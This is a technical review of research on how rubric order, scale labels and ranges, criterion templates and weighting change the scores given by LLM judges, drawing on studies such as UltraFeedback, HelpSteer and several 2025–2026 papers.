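A rubric usually lists its scores from lowest to highest. In *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Li, Dou and colleagues (2025) reversed the list but kept each description with its score, so a 5 still meant the best work but now came first. Across four collections of chatbot answers, GPT-4o changed 20% to 24% of its scores, and Qwen3-8B, a much smaller model, changed 32% to 46%. Most of the changes were small. On one collection, GPT-4o's changed scores moved by an average of 1.2 points on the five-point scale.

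These figures include noise, because Li and colleagues did not rerun the identical prompt for comparison. In *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?*, Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues (2026) gave six open models ten versions of a five-point rubric, with each score appearing twice in each position. This design can separate a preference for a position in the list from a preference for a score. A judge influenced only by the descriptions would choose each position 20% of the time.

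When scoring summaries, Gemma 3 27B chose the option listed last 31% of the time and the one listed first only 12%. GPT-OSS-20B favored the first option, choosing it 28% of the time and the last 17%. GPT-OSS-120B was close to even. Because the direction of the bias varies by model, no single order can correct it in every judge. When Xu and colleagues wrote the options as continuous prose instead of a list, the average strength of the bias rose by about a fifth.

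The order of the criteria also affects the scores when one prompt asks for several. Xu and colleagues rotated four criteria for summaries and six for stories, so that each criterion appeared in every position. Position had a statistically significant effect in 58 of 60 combinations of judge and criterion. The average gap between a criterion's best and worst positions ranged from 0.21 to 0.53 points on a five-point scale, depending on the judge and type of text. The largest single gap was 0.80 points, for Qwen3.5-9B on summaries.

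A possible explanation is that the judge writes its scores one after another, so earlier scores can influence later ones. The experiment does not test this. It also uses the same criteria throughout, so it does not show what happens when criteria are added or removed.

These half-point shifts could change rankings because they differed between answers. Xu and colleagues compared rankings from the usual order of scores with rankings from an average over the ten orders. The top answer changed on 15% to 41% of prompts, depending on the judge and the collection. Some of the new winners may already have been tied for first. With four candidates and only five possible scores, two answers will often share first place under the usual order, and averaging is likely to separate them.

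### Labels and direction of the scale

Li and colleagues also replaced the numbers 1 to 5 with the letter grades E to A or with Roman numerals. GPT-4o changed 18% to 20% of its scores with letter grades and 16% to 23% with Roman numerals. The largest effect was on Qwen3-32B, which changed 52% of its scores on one collection when the labels became Roman numerals.

However, agreement with the reference scores barely changed. On that collection, GPT-4.1 produced the reference scores, and Qwen's rank correlation with them rose from 0.70 to 0.72. Many scores can change without much effect on the ranking if most of them move in the same direction.

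The results of Li and colleagues support testing unconventional rubrics, such as ones with letters or a descending order, on the judge being used, but not recommending them in general. The paper recommends them because they sometimes improved agreement with the reference scores, but the same change can affect judges differently. On BiGGen Bench, which tests abilities such as reasoning and following instructions, Roman numerals raised GPT-4o's correlation with human scores from 0.567 to 0.575 but lowered Qwen3-32B's from 0.542 to 0.514.

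A stronger test reverses what the numbers mean. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?*, changed "5 = Excellent" to "1 = Excellent" and reversed the other levels to match. They then subtracted each new score from 6, so a judge that followed the descriptions would end up with the same score as before. As in JudgeSense, they measured the loss of agreement against the agreement between two runs of the original rubric.

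The table shows the results of four of the seven judges on a collection of news summaries. The losses come from unrounded figures.

| Judge | Agreement when the same rubric runs twice | Agreement after reversing the scale | Loss from reversal |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 90.1% | 65.2% | 24.9 points |
| Gemma 4 31B | 97.7% | 80.8% | 16.9 points |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 78.2% | 70.5% | 7.7 points |
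| GPT-5.4 | 86.2% | 81.9% | 4.2 points |

Gemma and GPT-5.4 both kept about 81% of their scores after the reversal, but the repeat runs suggest that the reversal affected Gemma more. Gemma's scores almost never change when the input stays the same, so the reversal must account for most of its changed scores. GPT-5.4's scores change fairly often even without the reversal.

Across five collections, agreement fell for 34 of the 35 combinations of judge and collection, and for 30 it fell by more than two percentage points. It fell most on the one collection with a ten-point scale, by 6.7 to 33.3 percentage points. As in JudgeSense, a scale with more possible scores gives more chances to disagree, so losses on scales of different lengths are not directly comparable.

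One weakness is that the main results use repeat runs of only the normal rubric, and judges may be noisier with the reversed one. Kim and colleagues checked this on the summaries with GPT-4o-mini, which repeated 90.2% of its scores with the normal rubric and 86.6% with the reversed one. Using the average of the two as the baseline reduced the loss from 25.2 to 23.4 points, so most of the effect remained.

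The size of the effect also depended on the criterion. For six of the seven judges, the reversal affected coherence or relevance most and consistency with the source article least. Kim and colleagues suggest that judges are steadier when they can check a summary against a text. This is only a hypothesis, because GPT-5.4, the exception, had its largest loss on consistency, and safety was among the most affected qualities in another collection even though its criteria are fairly explicit.

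### Range of the scale

Fujinuma (2025), in *Contrastive Decoding Mitigates Score Range Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, found that moving a five-point scale up or down considerably changed the correlation between models' and humans' scores for the coherence of news summaries. Going from 1–5 to 2–6 should only add one to every score, which would leave the correlation unchanged.

| Judge | 0–4 | 1–5 | 2–6 | 3–7 |
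|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.384 | 0.309 | 0.257 | 0.426 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 0.452 | 0.468 | 0.313 | 0.336 |

The figures are rank correlations with human scores, so the range affected how the judge ranked the summaries, not just how high the scores were. Llama models tended to give a 4 on the 2–6 scale whatever the quality of the summary, which left little basis for ranking them. The familiar 1–5 range was best for Qwen but not for Llama. All the models in this study had at most 14 billion parameters, so the result may not apply to much larger judges.

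In *Same Judgment, Different Scores*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested a wider set of thirteen ranges, from ordinary ones such as 0–10 and 0–100 to odd ones such as 0.74–1.48. GPT-5-mini both wrote the answers and judged them, and the researchers kept the criteria and answers the same for every range. To compare the scores, they converted each one into its position within its range, on a scale from 0 to 100.

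Compared with scores on a 0–5 scale, 14.2% of scores moved by more than 10 points out of 100, and 5.7% moved by more than 20. Rounding alone would explain few of the larger moves, because whole-number steps on a 0–5 scale equal 20 converted points, and rounding to the nearest step shifts a score by at most 10. But ordinary noise contributes to these rates.

Average scores on Arena-Hard, a set of difficult user requests, fell from 97.4 with a 0–5 scale to 93.3 with a 0–10 scale and 88.3 with a 0.3–0.7 scale. Anyone comparing two chatbots would therefore need to judge both on the same scale, because the scale alone could produce a four-point gap.

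The most extreme results came from ranges with awkward endpoints. On a scale from 6.2 to 7.2, an average of 81.5% of scores moved by more than 10 points, compared with 16.0% on a scale from 6 to 7. This may be because judges tend to give round numbers. A judge that gives a very good answer 7.0 instead of the maximum of 7.2 takes off 20 converted points, but the deduction may not reflect any flaw in the answer. Few people would choose such a scale, so these results are more useful for understanding how judges handle numbers than for estimating the likely error in practice.

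Kim and colleagues conclude that tasks requiring judgement are more sensitive to the range than tasks with checkable answers, with average disagreement rates of 19.9% and 11.8%. Much of this difference comes from counting IFEval, which tests whether answers follow explicit instructions, as a judgement task. IFEval had the highest disagreement rate, 26.0%. Moving it to the checkable group would change the averages to 17.9% and 14.6%.

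The rates also vary between experiments. For the range 0.74–1.48, 28.8% of Arena-Hard scores moved by more than 10 points in one set of results and 13.8% in another. The range was the same, so the gap must come from noise or some difference in the set-up. The ordering of the more extreme ranges is clearer than the exact percentages.

In *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had twelve graduate students and six models score the same 150 items on scales of 0–5, 0–10 and 0–100. They measured agreement between the average human score and the average model score with the intraclass correlation, which reaches 1 only if the scores themselves match, not just their rankings. Agreement was highest on the 0–5 scale, at 0.853, compared with 0.840 on the 0–100 scale and 0.805 on the 0–10 scale.

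With 150 items, the lead of 0–5 over 0–100 is too small to show which scale is better, and on MT-Bench the 0–10 scale came out best. The human raters also agreed with each other slightly less on the 0–10 scale, which may partly explain its poor result. Everyone could use fractions on every scale, so the differences do not come from a lack of available scores.

On average, each model's agreement with itself across the three scales was 0.95 when it rated how toxic a text was, but 0.74 when it rated MT-Bench's open-ended answers. The models ran at temperature 1, so noise lowers both figures and may explain some of the gap.

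### How much does the verdict depend on the answer?

These experiments all change the rubric and keep the answer the same. Changing the answer instead is also useful, because a judge whose scores barely depend on its input would also be unaffected by cosmetic changes to a rubric. In *RubricRobustness* (2026), Sharma, Kenstler and Liu reversed the meaning of statements in answers, deleted parts at random, or added irrelevant text, then measured how far the scores fell. They used HealthBench and WildBench, which contains real requests from chatbot users.

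Scores fell sharply when edits reversed the meaning of statements. The slope (how steeply the score falls as the damage increases) was about −0.38 on HealthBench and −0.55 on WildBench. Irrelevant additions had much less effect, and often had to change more than 35% of the sentences to lower the score by a quarter.

The weak response to padding may be a fault of the rubric rather than the judge. If every criterion concerns a fact that the answer should contain, an answer with all the facts deserves full marks even if it includes several paragraphs of irrelevant text. Sharma and colleagues therefore recommend such tests to find qualities that a rubric fails to cover. The results do not measure sensitivity to wording, since the rubrics stayed the same.

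In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge*, Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues (2026) trained a classifier, a model that sorts texts into categories, to predict a judge's verdict from the rubric criterion alone, without the medical conversation or the answer. The judge, Qwen2.5-7B, decided whether answers from four other models met HealthBench criteria.

Plain accuracy would be misleading here because one verdict was much more common than the other. For Gemma's answers, the classifier was right 83% of the time, but always guessing the more common verdict would have been right 89% of the time. Bagaria and colleagues therefore also report balanced accuracy, which is the average of the classifier's accuracy on criteria the judge considered met and its accuracy on those the judge considered unmet. Always guessing the same verdict scores 50% on this measure, while the classifier scored between 80% and 88%, depending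 on which model wrote the answers.

Some criteria are harder to meet than others, so this doesn't necessarily mean that the judge decides before reading the answer. Most medical answers will recommend seeing a doctor, but far fewer will give the correct dose for a child's weight. Suppose half the criteria are easy and 90% of answers meet them, while the other half are hard and only 10% do. A classifier that predicts success on every easy criterion and failure on every hard one will have a balanced accuracy of 90%, even if the judge reads every answer and never makes a mistake.

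Bagaria and colleagues tested the classifier on criteria it had not seen in training. They also tried three other language models as classifiers, as well as a simple method based on word frequencies. They trained the classifier on the standard HealthBench criteria and tested it on a harder set, and vice versa. They then repeated the experiment on ResearchRubrics, which contains research questions outside medicine. Prediction stayed above chance, so the pattern does not depend on one classifier or one benchmark.

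None of these checks rules out difficulty as an explanation, because a demanding criterion remains demanding whichever classifier is used. Differences in wording may also reflect difficulty, since the criteria that the judge considered unmet were longer on average, and longer criteria may require more. A better check would be to have doctors assess the same answers, then test whether the rubric predicts the judge's errors. The reported scores from repeated splits of the training data match those from a separate test set to three decimal places on all 20 measures, which would be a remarkable coincidence if the two tests were independent.

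Bagaria and colleagues ran two further experiments to address the difficulty objection. In the first, another small model, Mistral-7B, wrote one answer that met a criterion and one that violated it. Both answers were judged against the same criterion, so its difficulty could not explain a failure to tell them apart. The judge got both verdicts right in only 186 of 493 cases (38%), gave both answers the same verdict in 219, and got both wrong in 88.

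Random guessing would get both verdicts right 25% of the time, so Qwen did only modestly better than chance. It judged about 60% of the individual answers correctly. Bagaria and colleagues inspected the pairs by hand, but acknowledge that faulty answers or ambiguous criteria may have contributed to the poor result. The result shows a serious weakness in this particular judge, a small model from 2024. It does not conflict with the sharp falls in score reported in *RubricRobustness*, since a HealthBench score combines many criteria and can fall even if the judge misses some of the damage.

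In the second experiment, Mistral-7B reversed the criterion while the answer stayed the same. The verdict changed as expected for 17% of Gemma's answers and 32% of Llama's. Nearly all the other answers failed both versions of the criterion, which isn't always a mistake. If one version requires advice to go to hospital and the other requires advice to stay at home, an answer that mentions neither fails both. An answer is only certain to meet one of the two if the reversed criterion is a strict negation, such as "does not advise going to hospital".

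Neither experiment shows that the judge takes its verdict from the rubric's wording. A judge that understands medical answers poorly would also fail to tell good ones from bad, whatever the wording. Researchers could separate the two explanations by checking whether the unchanged verdicts were mostly the ones the classifier had predicted from the criterion alone.

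## How do helpfulness and correctness templates shape a judgement?

A different verdict may be justified when a judge is asked about helpfulness instead of correctness, depending on how its template defines the two qualities. UltraFeedback is a useful case because GPT-4 scored the same answers both on four separate criteria and overall. *UltraFeedback* (Cui, Yuan and colleagues, 2024) took 63,967 instructions from six public collections and had four language models, picked at random from a pool of 17, respond to each. The dataset dates from 2023, but researchers still use it. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) applied the same four criteria with a much newer judge, Qwen3-235B.

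The models that wrote the answers had received different instructions, including one to admit uncertainty with words such as "probably" and another to write interesting and engaging content. The collection therefore likely contains many answers that are better by one criterion and worse by another.

### Four templates and an overall score

GPT-4 rated the answers from 1 to 5 for instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness, with a description of each score. Cui and colleagues printed the instruction-following template as an example. Melikidze and colleagues printed adapted versions of all four, which the table summarises. Their instruction-following scale is nearly identical to the original, so the other three are probably close too.

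| Criterion | Score of 1 | Score of 3 | Score of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction-following | Unrelated to the task | Meets the goal or the restrictions but not both, or deviates slightly from both | Meets every requirement |
| Truthfulness | Entirely unreliable | Truthful overall, with a partial misunderstanding | Nothing false or made up |
| Honesty | Confident and entirely wrong | Declines to answer, is confident with minor errors, or is unsure with significant ones | Correct and confident, or precise about where it may be wrong |
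| Helpfulness | Significant inaccuracies | Accurate, useful and meets the task's requirements | Accurate, in-depth and comprehensive |

A single factual error can lower the truthfulness score, the honesty score if the answer is worded confidently, and the helpfulness score, which it can hold down to 1 or 2. Cui and colleagues averaged the four scores with equal weights, but accuracy affects the average more than a one-quarter weight would suggest.

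The definition of honesty is also narrower than the everyday one. A correct but hesitant answer gets 4, while a correct and confident one gets 5. Few people would call the hesitant answer less honest, and a judge given only the word "honesty" might not score the two differently.

The instruction-following template doesn't ask for detail beyond what the task requires, but GPT-4 could still mark an answer down for lacking it. In one example from Cui and colleagues, a user asked for the general consensus on the best time to take vitamin D. A two-sentence answer recommending the morning or afternoon got 3, partly because it "lacks detail". A much longer answer with a numbered list of considerations got 5. One example can't show how often judges let one quality affect the score for another, but it does show that a criterion's name doesn't fully describe what the score measures.

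Cui and colleagues used a fifth template to generate critiques. It instructs GPT-4 to act as a teacher and give specific, constructive feedback that considers helpfulness, truthfulness, honesty and instruction-following together. GPT-4 must not reveal a reference answer or add requirements the user did not set, and it need not be polite. After commenting, it scores the answer's overall quality from 1 to 10. The template does not describe any of the ten scores or specify how much each criterion should count, so GPT-4 has to determine both.

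### Does the helpfulness template presuppose correctness?

Accuracy determines the score only at the bottom of the scale. An answer with significant inaccuracies gets 1 and an answer with potentially confusing errors gets 2, however comprehensive it is. Answers that score 3 or higher are all accurate and differ only in the amount and depth of their information.

Suppose a user asks for the capital of Australia. "Canberra" is correct and complete, but it seems to deserve only a 3 because it only meets the task's requirements. An answer that also explains why the country did not choose Sydney or Melbourne could get a 4 or 5. The template tells the judge to value conciseness, but none of the five score descriptions mentions length, so a judge that relies on them would have no clear way to penalise padding.

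The next table applies the four templates to three invented answers, all of which do what the user asked.

| Criterion | Long answer with a major error | Short correct answer | Long correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction-following | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Truthfulness | 3 | 5 | 5 |
| Honesty | 2 | 5 | 5 |
| Helpfulness | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| Average | 3.0 | 4.5 | 5.0 |

On helpfulness alone, the short correct answer scores one point above the flawed answer and two points below the long correct one, so extra detail adds more to the score than avoiding the error does. In the average score, avoiding the error adds 1.5 points and the extra detail adds only 0.5. Truthfulness alone would give the two correct answers the same score. The choice of template changes the gaps between these answers, but none of the templates reverses their order.

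When one answer is a refusal, the template can change which answer ranks higher. Suppose one model replies "I don't know" and another gives a confident, on-topic answer with a major error. The refusal contains nothing false, so it should get 5 for truthfulness, while the flawed answer should get perhaps 3. For instruction-following, the flawed answer should score much higher. The refusal doesn't fit the helpfulness scale well, because it has no inaccuracies to justify a 1 or 2 and no useful information to justify a 3, so two judges could follow the helpfulness template carefully and still disagree.

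### An average of four scores or one overall score

Cui and colleagues tested whether the criterion scores or the overall scores make better training data for a reward model, which learns from pairs of answers to predict which one people would prefer. For each pair, training reduces the loss

$$L=-\log\sigma(r_c-r_r-m),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

Here $r_c$ is the reward the model assigns to the answer the judge scored higher, and $r_r$ is the reward it assigns to the other. The margin $m$ grows with the gap between the judge's scores. If $r_c$ exceeds $r_r$ by 1, the loss is 0.31 with no margin and 0.69 with a margin of 1, so training pushes the two rewards further apart when the judge's scores differ widely. A template can therefore affect training by changing the size of the gap as well as which answer scores higher.

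The researchers trained two versions of UltraRM, a reward model with 13 billion parameters. About 45% of the roughly 750,000 training pairs came from UltraFeedback and the rest from three other preference collections. For the UltraFeedback pairs, one version used the average of the four criterion scores and the other used the overall score from the critique template. The table shows how often each version picked the answer that people preferred.

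| Test set | Trained on criterion averages | Trained on overall scores |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic Helpful | 71.0% | 71.0% |
| OpenAI WebGPT | 65.2% | 62.0% |
| OpenAI Summarization | 74.0% | 73.0% |
| Stanford SHP | 73.7% | 73.6% |
| Average | 71.0% | 69.9% |

WebGPT, a set of answers to questions, accounts for about three-quarters of the difference in the averages. It was also the only test set with no related pairs in the training data. For the other three, both versions had trained on data from the same source as the test, which may have hidden any harm the overall scores caused. A third version, trained only on UltraFeedback's criterion averages, scored 65.1% on WebGPT, higher than the overall-score version, which had more training data.

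WebGPT contains almost 20,000 pairs, so chance variation in the test questions is unlikely to explain a gap of 3.2 percentage points. But Cui and colleagues report only one result for each version, so we can't tell how much the accuracy varies between training runs. The two kinds of score also differ in several ways besides the number of criteria.

| Feature | Criterion scores | Overall score |
|---|---|---|
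| Answers in the prompt | Four at once | One |
| Scale | 1 to 5 | 1 to 10 |
| Descriptions of the scores | Yes | No |
| Scores for each answer | Four, then averaged | One |
| Written comments | Reasons for the score | Advice on how to improve |

Cui and colleagues acknowledge the first difference. GPT-4 can compare four answers and apply one standard when it rates them together, but it may be stricter with one than with another when it rates them in separate requests. The gain could therefore come from rating the answers together rather than from separating the criteria.

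The number of scores is another possible explanation. If the noise in four scores is independent, their average is half as noisy as a single score (1/√4). Asking for an overall score four times and averaging the results might bring some of the same benefit without separate criteria. For UltraFeedback, the reduction in noise is probably smaller than half, because misreading an answer could affect all four scores.

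A cleaner test would show the judge the same four answers and change only the criteria. The distilabel library from Argilla, a developer of data-labelling tools, makes this fairly easy. It includes UltraFeedback's four criteria and adds a fifth option, an overall rating from a single prompt. It takes a list of answers to each instruction, so a researcher could compare the overall rating with the average of the four criteria without changing how many answers the judge sees.

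Some later work favours separate criteria. Melikidze and colleagues chose them because an earlier study by Ivison and colleagues found them most effective for synthetic data. Their judge rates each answer without comparing it with other answers to the same prompt, but they did not test this scheme against a single overall template. Shen, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *RMBoost*, argue that labelling errors often arise when a model must weigh several qualities at once. That would explain the advantage of criterion averages, but they offer it as the intuition behind a different method of making training pairs, not as a finding from comparing templates.

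Overall judgements can also make good training data. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) used human annotators' preferences to train reward models that scored 82.4% on RM-Bench and 73.7% on JudgeBench, about ten percentage points above the best earlier results. This is evidence against a general rule that useful preference data must come from separate criteria. It is only weak evidence about GPT-4's overall scores, because the label source, answers and models all differ from UltraFeedback's.

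### Harsh critiques with top marks

Some of UltraFeedback's released overall scores were wrong. While preparing data for Notus, a chat model, Argilla's staff sorted the preferred answers by overall score and noticed that many of the highest-scoring ones were poor. They narrowed the problem down to about 2,000 examples. dvilasuero reports in the model's documentation that the critiques for these examples were highly negative, but the overall score was usually 10, the maximum.

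dvsrepo (2023), in *Curate UltraFeedack dataset's overall_score*, a public bug report, describes the fault as turning the lowest scores, of 1 or less, into high ones such as 10, 8 or 7.5. The suggested repair was to divide the affected scores by ten, which would make sense if a decimal point had gone missing or moved. The fault would then lie in how a program read or stored the score rather than in GPT-4's judgement.

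Another contributor looked for more cases by using a classifier to find critiques with a negative tone and high scores. It found about 1,800 with a score of 10. But the classifier labelled one critique as positive with 99% confidence even though it described the answer as missing, so the count is only a rough guide to how many scores were wrong.

It is unclear whether the faulty scores were in the data for UltraRM's overall-score version. If they were, their direct effect was probably limited. A useless answer with a 10 can wrongly rank above the three other answers to the same instruction, so 2,000 such answers would produce at most 6,000 reversed pairs, or 1.8% of those from UltraFeedback. However, these pairs would have some of the largest margins, because a false 10 is far above an ordinary score. The fault could therefore explain part of the 1.1-point difference in average accuracy,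 but measuring how much would require retraining the model.

For Notus, Argilla replaced the overall scores with averages of the criterion scores before it repaired the data. According to dvilasuero, this changed the preferred answer for about 50% of the instructions. Two unrelated ways of choosing among four answers would disagree 75% of the time, so the two sets of scores agreed more often than chance but still often led to different choices.

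The known fault can explain very little of this, since 2,000 examples are about 3% of the instructions. Ties may explain much more. Counts in the bug report suggest that the best overall score was between 8 and 9 for about half of the instructions. If several answers share the top score, the choice among them is arbitrary, and the top answer will often be different under a finer score, such as an average of four scores. To avoid small differences, Shen and colleagues paired the best and worst answers only if their overall scores differed by at least 1.5 points. Roughly a third of their examples did not meet this condition.

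Melikidze and colleagues found that ties can remain after averaging. When their judge gave whole-number scores for all four criteria, the averages were identical for 14.7% of the pairs they tested. They eliminated these ties by weighting each possible score by the probability the judge assigned to it. If the judge gives a 4 a probability of 0.6 and a 5 a probability of 0.4, the answer scores 4.4 instead of 4.

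The 50% figure therefore reflects ties, noise, a different scale and a different number of answers in the prompt as well as the change of criteria, so it does not estimate how often criteria alone change the winner. It is still a good reason to check which scores a given version of UltraFeedback uses.

### What predicts helpfulness when people give the scores?

Human annotators, not a model, scored HelpSteer's 37,120 answers from 0 to 4 on helpfulness, the overall measure, and on the four criteria in the table. The figures are correlations with helpfulness. *HelpSteer* (2023) describes the original collection, and *HelpSteer2* (2024) compares it with its successor.

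| Criterion | What it measures | HelpSteer | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | Whether the answer has all the relevant facts and no errors | 0.85 | 0.94 |
| Coherence | Whether it is clear and consistent | 0.63 | 0.50 |
| Verbosity | How much detail it has for what the user asked | 0.26 | 0.06 |
| Complexity | How much expertise it takes to write | 0.24 | 0.18 |

Correctness predicts helpfulness best in both collections. The two scores share 73% of their variation in HelpSteer and 89% in HelpSteer2 (the square of their correlation). *HelpSteer* also reports a regression, which estimates each criterion's contribution with the others held fixed. All four contributions were statistically significant, but with more than 37,000 answers even a tiny contribution would be.

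A halo effect among the annotators would raise all the correlations, so these figures do not show that correctness causes people to find an answer helpful. The definition of correctness also covers missing facts, so an accurate but incomplete answer loses points for both correctness and helpfulness.

UltraFeedback and HelpSteer2 use "helpfulness" differently. In UltraFeedback, an accurate answer needs extra information to score above 3. In HelpSteer2, verbosity barely correlates with helpfulness, and answer length correlates only slightly more, at 0.08. Useful detail can still raise an answer's scores in HelpSteer2, but much of the effect is probably on the correctness score. A reward model trained on UltraFeedback's helpfulness scores could therefore favor longer answers more than one trained on HelpSteer2's.

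The correlations also allow a rough estimate of how often two criteria would favour different answers. If both scores follow a bell-shaped distribution and have a correlation of $r$, they put a random pair of answers in opposite orders with probability

$$P=\frac{\arccos r}{\pi}.$$

The probability is 0 when $r$ is 1 and one half when $r$ is 0. For correctness and helpfulness, the formula gives about 18% in HelpSteer and 11% in HelpSteer2. In HelpSteer2, it gives 33% for coherence and helpfulness and 48% for verbosity and helpfulness.

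Real scores from 0 to 4 are not bell-shaped and often tie, so these percentages are only approximate. The correlations also cover answers to many different questions, and two answers to the same question may be closer in quality, which would make the criteria conflict more often. Still, a high correlation does not make two criteria interchangeable. Even at a correlation of 0.94, choosing by correctness instead of helpfulness could change the winner in about one comparison in nine.

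### How weights decide the winner

After a judge scores two answers for helpfulness and correctness, the winner can still depend on how the scores are combined. If answer A gets 5 for helpfulness and 3 for correctness, and answer B gets 3 and 4, A has the higher average, but B wins if correctness has more than twice the weight of helpfulness.

| Weight of helpfulness to correctness | Answer A | Answer B | Winner |
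|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1 | 4.00 | 3.50 | A |
| 1 to 2 | 3.67 | 3.67 | Tie |
| 1 to 3 | 3.50 | 3.75 | B |

Answer A leads by two points on helpfulness and trails by one on correctness, so with weights $w_h$ and $w_c$ it wins if $2w_h>w_c$. The scores are the same in every row, so asking the judge again or rewriting the score descriptions would not settle which row to use. Someone has to decide how much a point of correctness should count against a point of helpfulness. A tutor helping students brainstorm might accept the first row, while a hospital checking information about drug doses would probably want the last.

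UltraFeedback's helpfulness template requires accuracy for a 5. If answer A's 3 for correctness meant that it contained errors, its 5 for helpfulness would be hard to explain under that template. The example works only if helpfulness is defined to exclude correctness, which has its own criterion. If both templates penalise the same error, changing the weights does not fully control how much the error counts.

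*JudgeProfile* (2026) separates judgement into two steps, perception and prioritisation. Perception is how a judge compares the answers on each quality, such as factual correctness or specificity. Prioritisation is how much weight the judge gives those differences when choosing a winner. Two judges may disagree because one missed an error that the other spotted, or because both spotted it but only one considered it decisive. A better-informed judge could fix the first kind of disagreement, but resolving the second requires deciding which qualities matter most.

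An overall score doesn't show whether judges who disagree saw different faults or cared about different ones. Cui and colleagues had three students compare 400 pairs of answers and found that any two of them agreed on 55% to 58% of the pairs, with ties allowed. GPT-4 agreed with the individual students slightly more often, at 59.7% on average. Without separate ratings for each criterion, we can't tell which explanation accounts for the disagreements.

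Some criteria need a direction as well as a weight. HelpSteer's verbosity score describes how detailed an answer is without indicating whether more detail is better. *ORBIT* (2026), which tests a way of steering a model's behaviour, uses HelpSteer's criteria to aim for higher helpfulness and coherence but lower verbosity. Someone writing a reference work might want higher verbosity. A simple average of HelpSteer's five scores would reward verbose answers.

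### Judging the same answers by a different criterion

The most direct test would have one judge compare the same pairs of answers for helpfulness and then for correctness, and count how often the winner changes. The scale and the rest of the prompt would stay the same, and repeat runs would measure noise. The available evidence approximates this test in different ways, but none of it provides a general rate for how often the winner changes between the two criteria.

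*Helpful or Safe?* compares UltraFeedback's labels on 500 randomly chosen pairs with the verdicts of reward models, which score answers without following a judging template. Two general-purpose models agreed with the labels on 73.0% and 74.6% of the pairs. A safety reward model agreed on only 45.2%, so it preferred the other answer more often than not.

With 500 pairs, chance alone would rarely produce a gap of nearly 30 percentage points between the general scorers and the safety scorer. But the safety scorer's agreement of 45.2% is only slightly below the 50% expected by chance (p = 0.033). Cui and colleagues did not deliberately include conversations about safety, so many pairs may have contained little for the safety scorer to judge. In that case, near-random agreement would not mean that the labels favour unsafe answers.

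The safety scores may also be unreliable. They come from one component of ArmoRM, a reward model that scores several qualities separately and combines them with weights that depend on the prompt. *Do reward models encode what their labels claim* points out that ArmoRM was tested only on its combined score, which could work well even if some components are noisy. *Helpful or Safe?* supports the view that UltraFeedback's labels reflect particular priorities, but does not establish how often helpfulness and safety truly conflict.

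Cui and colleagues made a smaller comparison, of correctness, after noticing that GPT-4's judgements differed from human annotators' on reasoning questions, including coding, mathematics and logic. They had an expert work out the right answers and count a win for their model only if its answer was right and the competing model's was wrong. By this standard, their model won 42.1% of the comparisons, tied 26.3% and lost 31.6%. These results closely matched the annotators' preferences, whereas GPT-4's judgements had included fewer ties and more losses.

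Two answers tie on correctness when both are right or both are wrong, so a general preference between them will often depend on something else, such as the clarity of the explanation. But the expert also knew the right answers, so the change of criterion may not explain why the expert's judgements differed from GPT-4's. GPT-4 may have valued other qualities, or it may have tried to judge correctness and made mistakes.

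*User-centric Subjective Leaderboard by Customizable Reward Modeling* (2025) comes closer to a direct test. Its researchers gave Qwen3 models of several sizes an explicit criterion for choosing between two answers. Some criteria supported the answer most people preferred, and others supported the less popular one. The models could choose either answer when the criterion called for it, so naming a criterion affected their verdicts.

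However, the models were considerably less accurate when the criterion favoured the less popular answer. The researchers attribute this to training, which may have taught the models to favour whatever most people like. Alternatively, these criteria may have been harder to apply. If the training explanation is right, counting changed winners would underestimate how often the criteria conflict, because the judge would sometimes keep choosing the popular answer after the criterion changed.

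## Does a model asked about one criterion judge that criterion?

Naming a criterion can change a model's verdict, but the verdict may still depend on other qualities. For example, a model asked to score coherence may take off points for spelling. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) describes this as a problem of discriminant validity, a test's ability to measure one quality separately from others.

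Researchers can make a text worse in one way and see which scores fall. They can also compare a model's scores for one criterion with people's scores for several. If the model's fluency scores match people's relevance scores better than they match people's fluency scores, they probably don't measure what people mean by fluency.

### Damaging one quality at a time

*Are LLM-based Evaluators Confusing NLG Quality Criteria?* (Hu, Gao et al., 2024) found such mismatches when GPT-3.5 scored summaries. The model's scores for different criteria were also more alike than experts' scores were. GPT-4 agreed with the experts more closely (an average correlation of 0.63, compared with 0.52 for GPT-3.5), but it seemed to confuse the criteria even more.

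They then organised 11 common criteria into a tree, so that readability, for example, includes coherence. Damaging one quality should lower its score and the scores of any broader criteria that include it. They damaged 1,000 short texts, mostly summaries and paraphrases, in 18 ways, using simple rules for four and GPT-4 for the rest. Forty annotators checked a sample, and their judgements matched the expected effects 94.4% of the time when they had detailed definitions.

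For criterion $c$ and damage $j$, the average fall in score is

$$d_{cj}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N}\left[s_c(x_k)-s_c(p_j(x_k))\right],$$

where $x_k$ is an original text, $p_j(x_k)$ is the damaged version and $s_c$ is the judge's score from 1 to 5. The fall should be large for criteria that the damage affects and zero for the others. The table shows some of GPT-3.5's results with detailed definitions.

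| Damage | Grammaticality | Coherence | Simplicity | Non-contradiction | Informativeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spelling mistakes | 3.65 | 1.16 | 1.30 | 1.22 | 0.61 |
| Facts that conflict with the source | 2.78 | 2.91 | 2.54 | 3.68 | 2.52 |
| Sentences in the wrong order | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.06 | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| A missing sentence | 0.02 | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.11 |

Spelling mistakes lowered the grammaticality score most, so GPT-3.5 distinguished the criteria to some extent. But conflicting facts lowered the grammaticality score almost as much as they lowered the contradiction score. A false statement could justify a lower informativeness score, since it may displace a true one, but it doesn't make a sentence ungrammatical. Noise probably doesn't explain the result, because abbreviating the texts changed no average score by more than 0.05.

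GPT-3.5 also missed damage that it should have penalised. Putting sentences in the wrong order lowered its coherence score by only 0.15, although the annotators agreed that it should matter. GPT-4, tested on a fifth of the texts, was better at penalising relevant damage but worse at ignoring irrelevant damage. Prometheus, a smaller model trained specifically as a judge, did worst at both.

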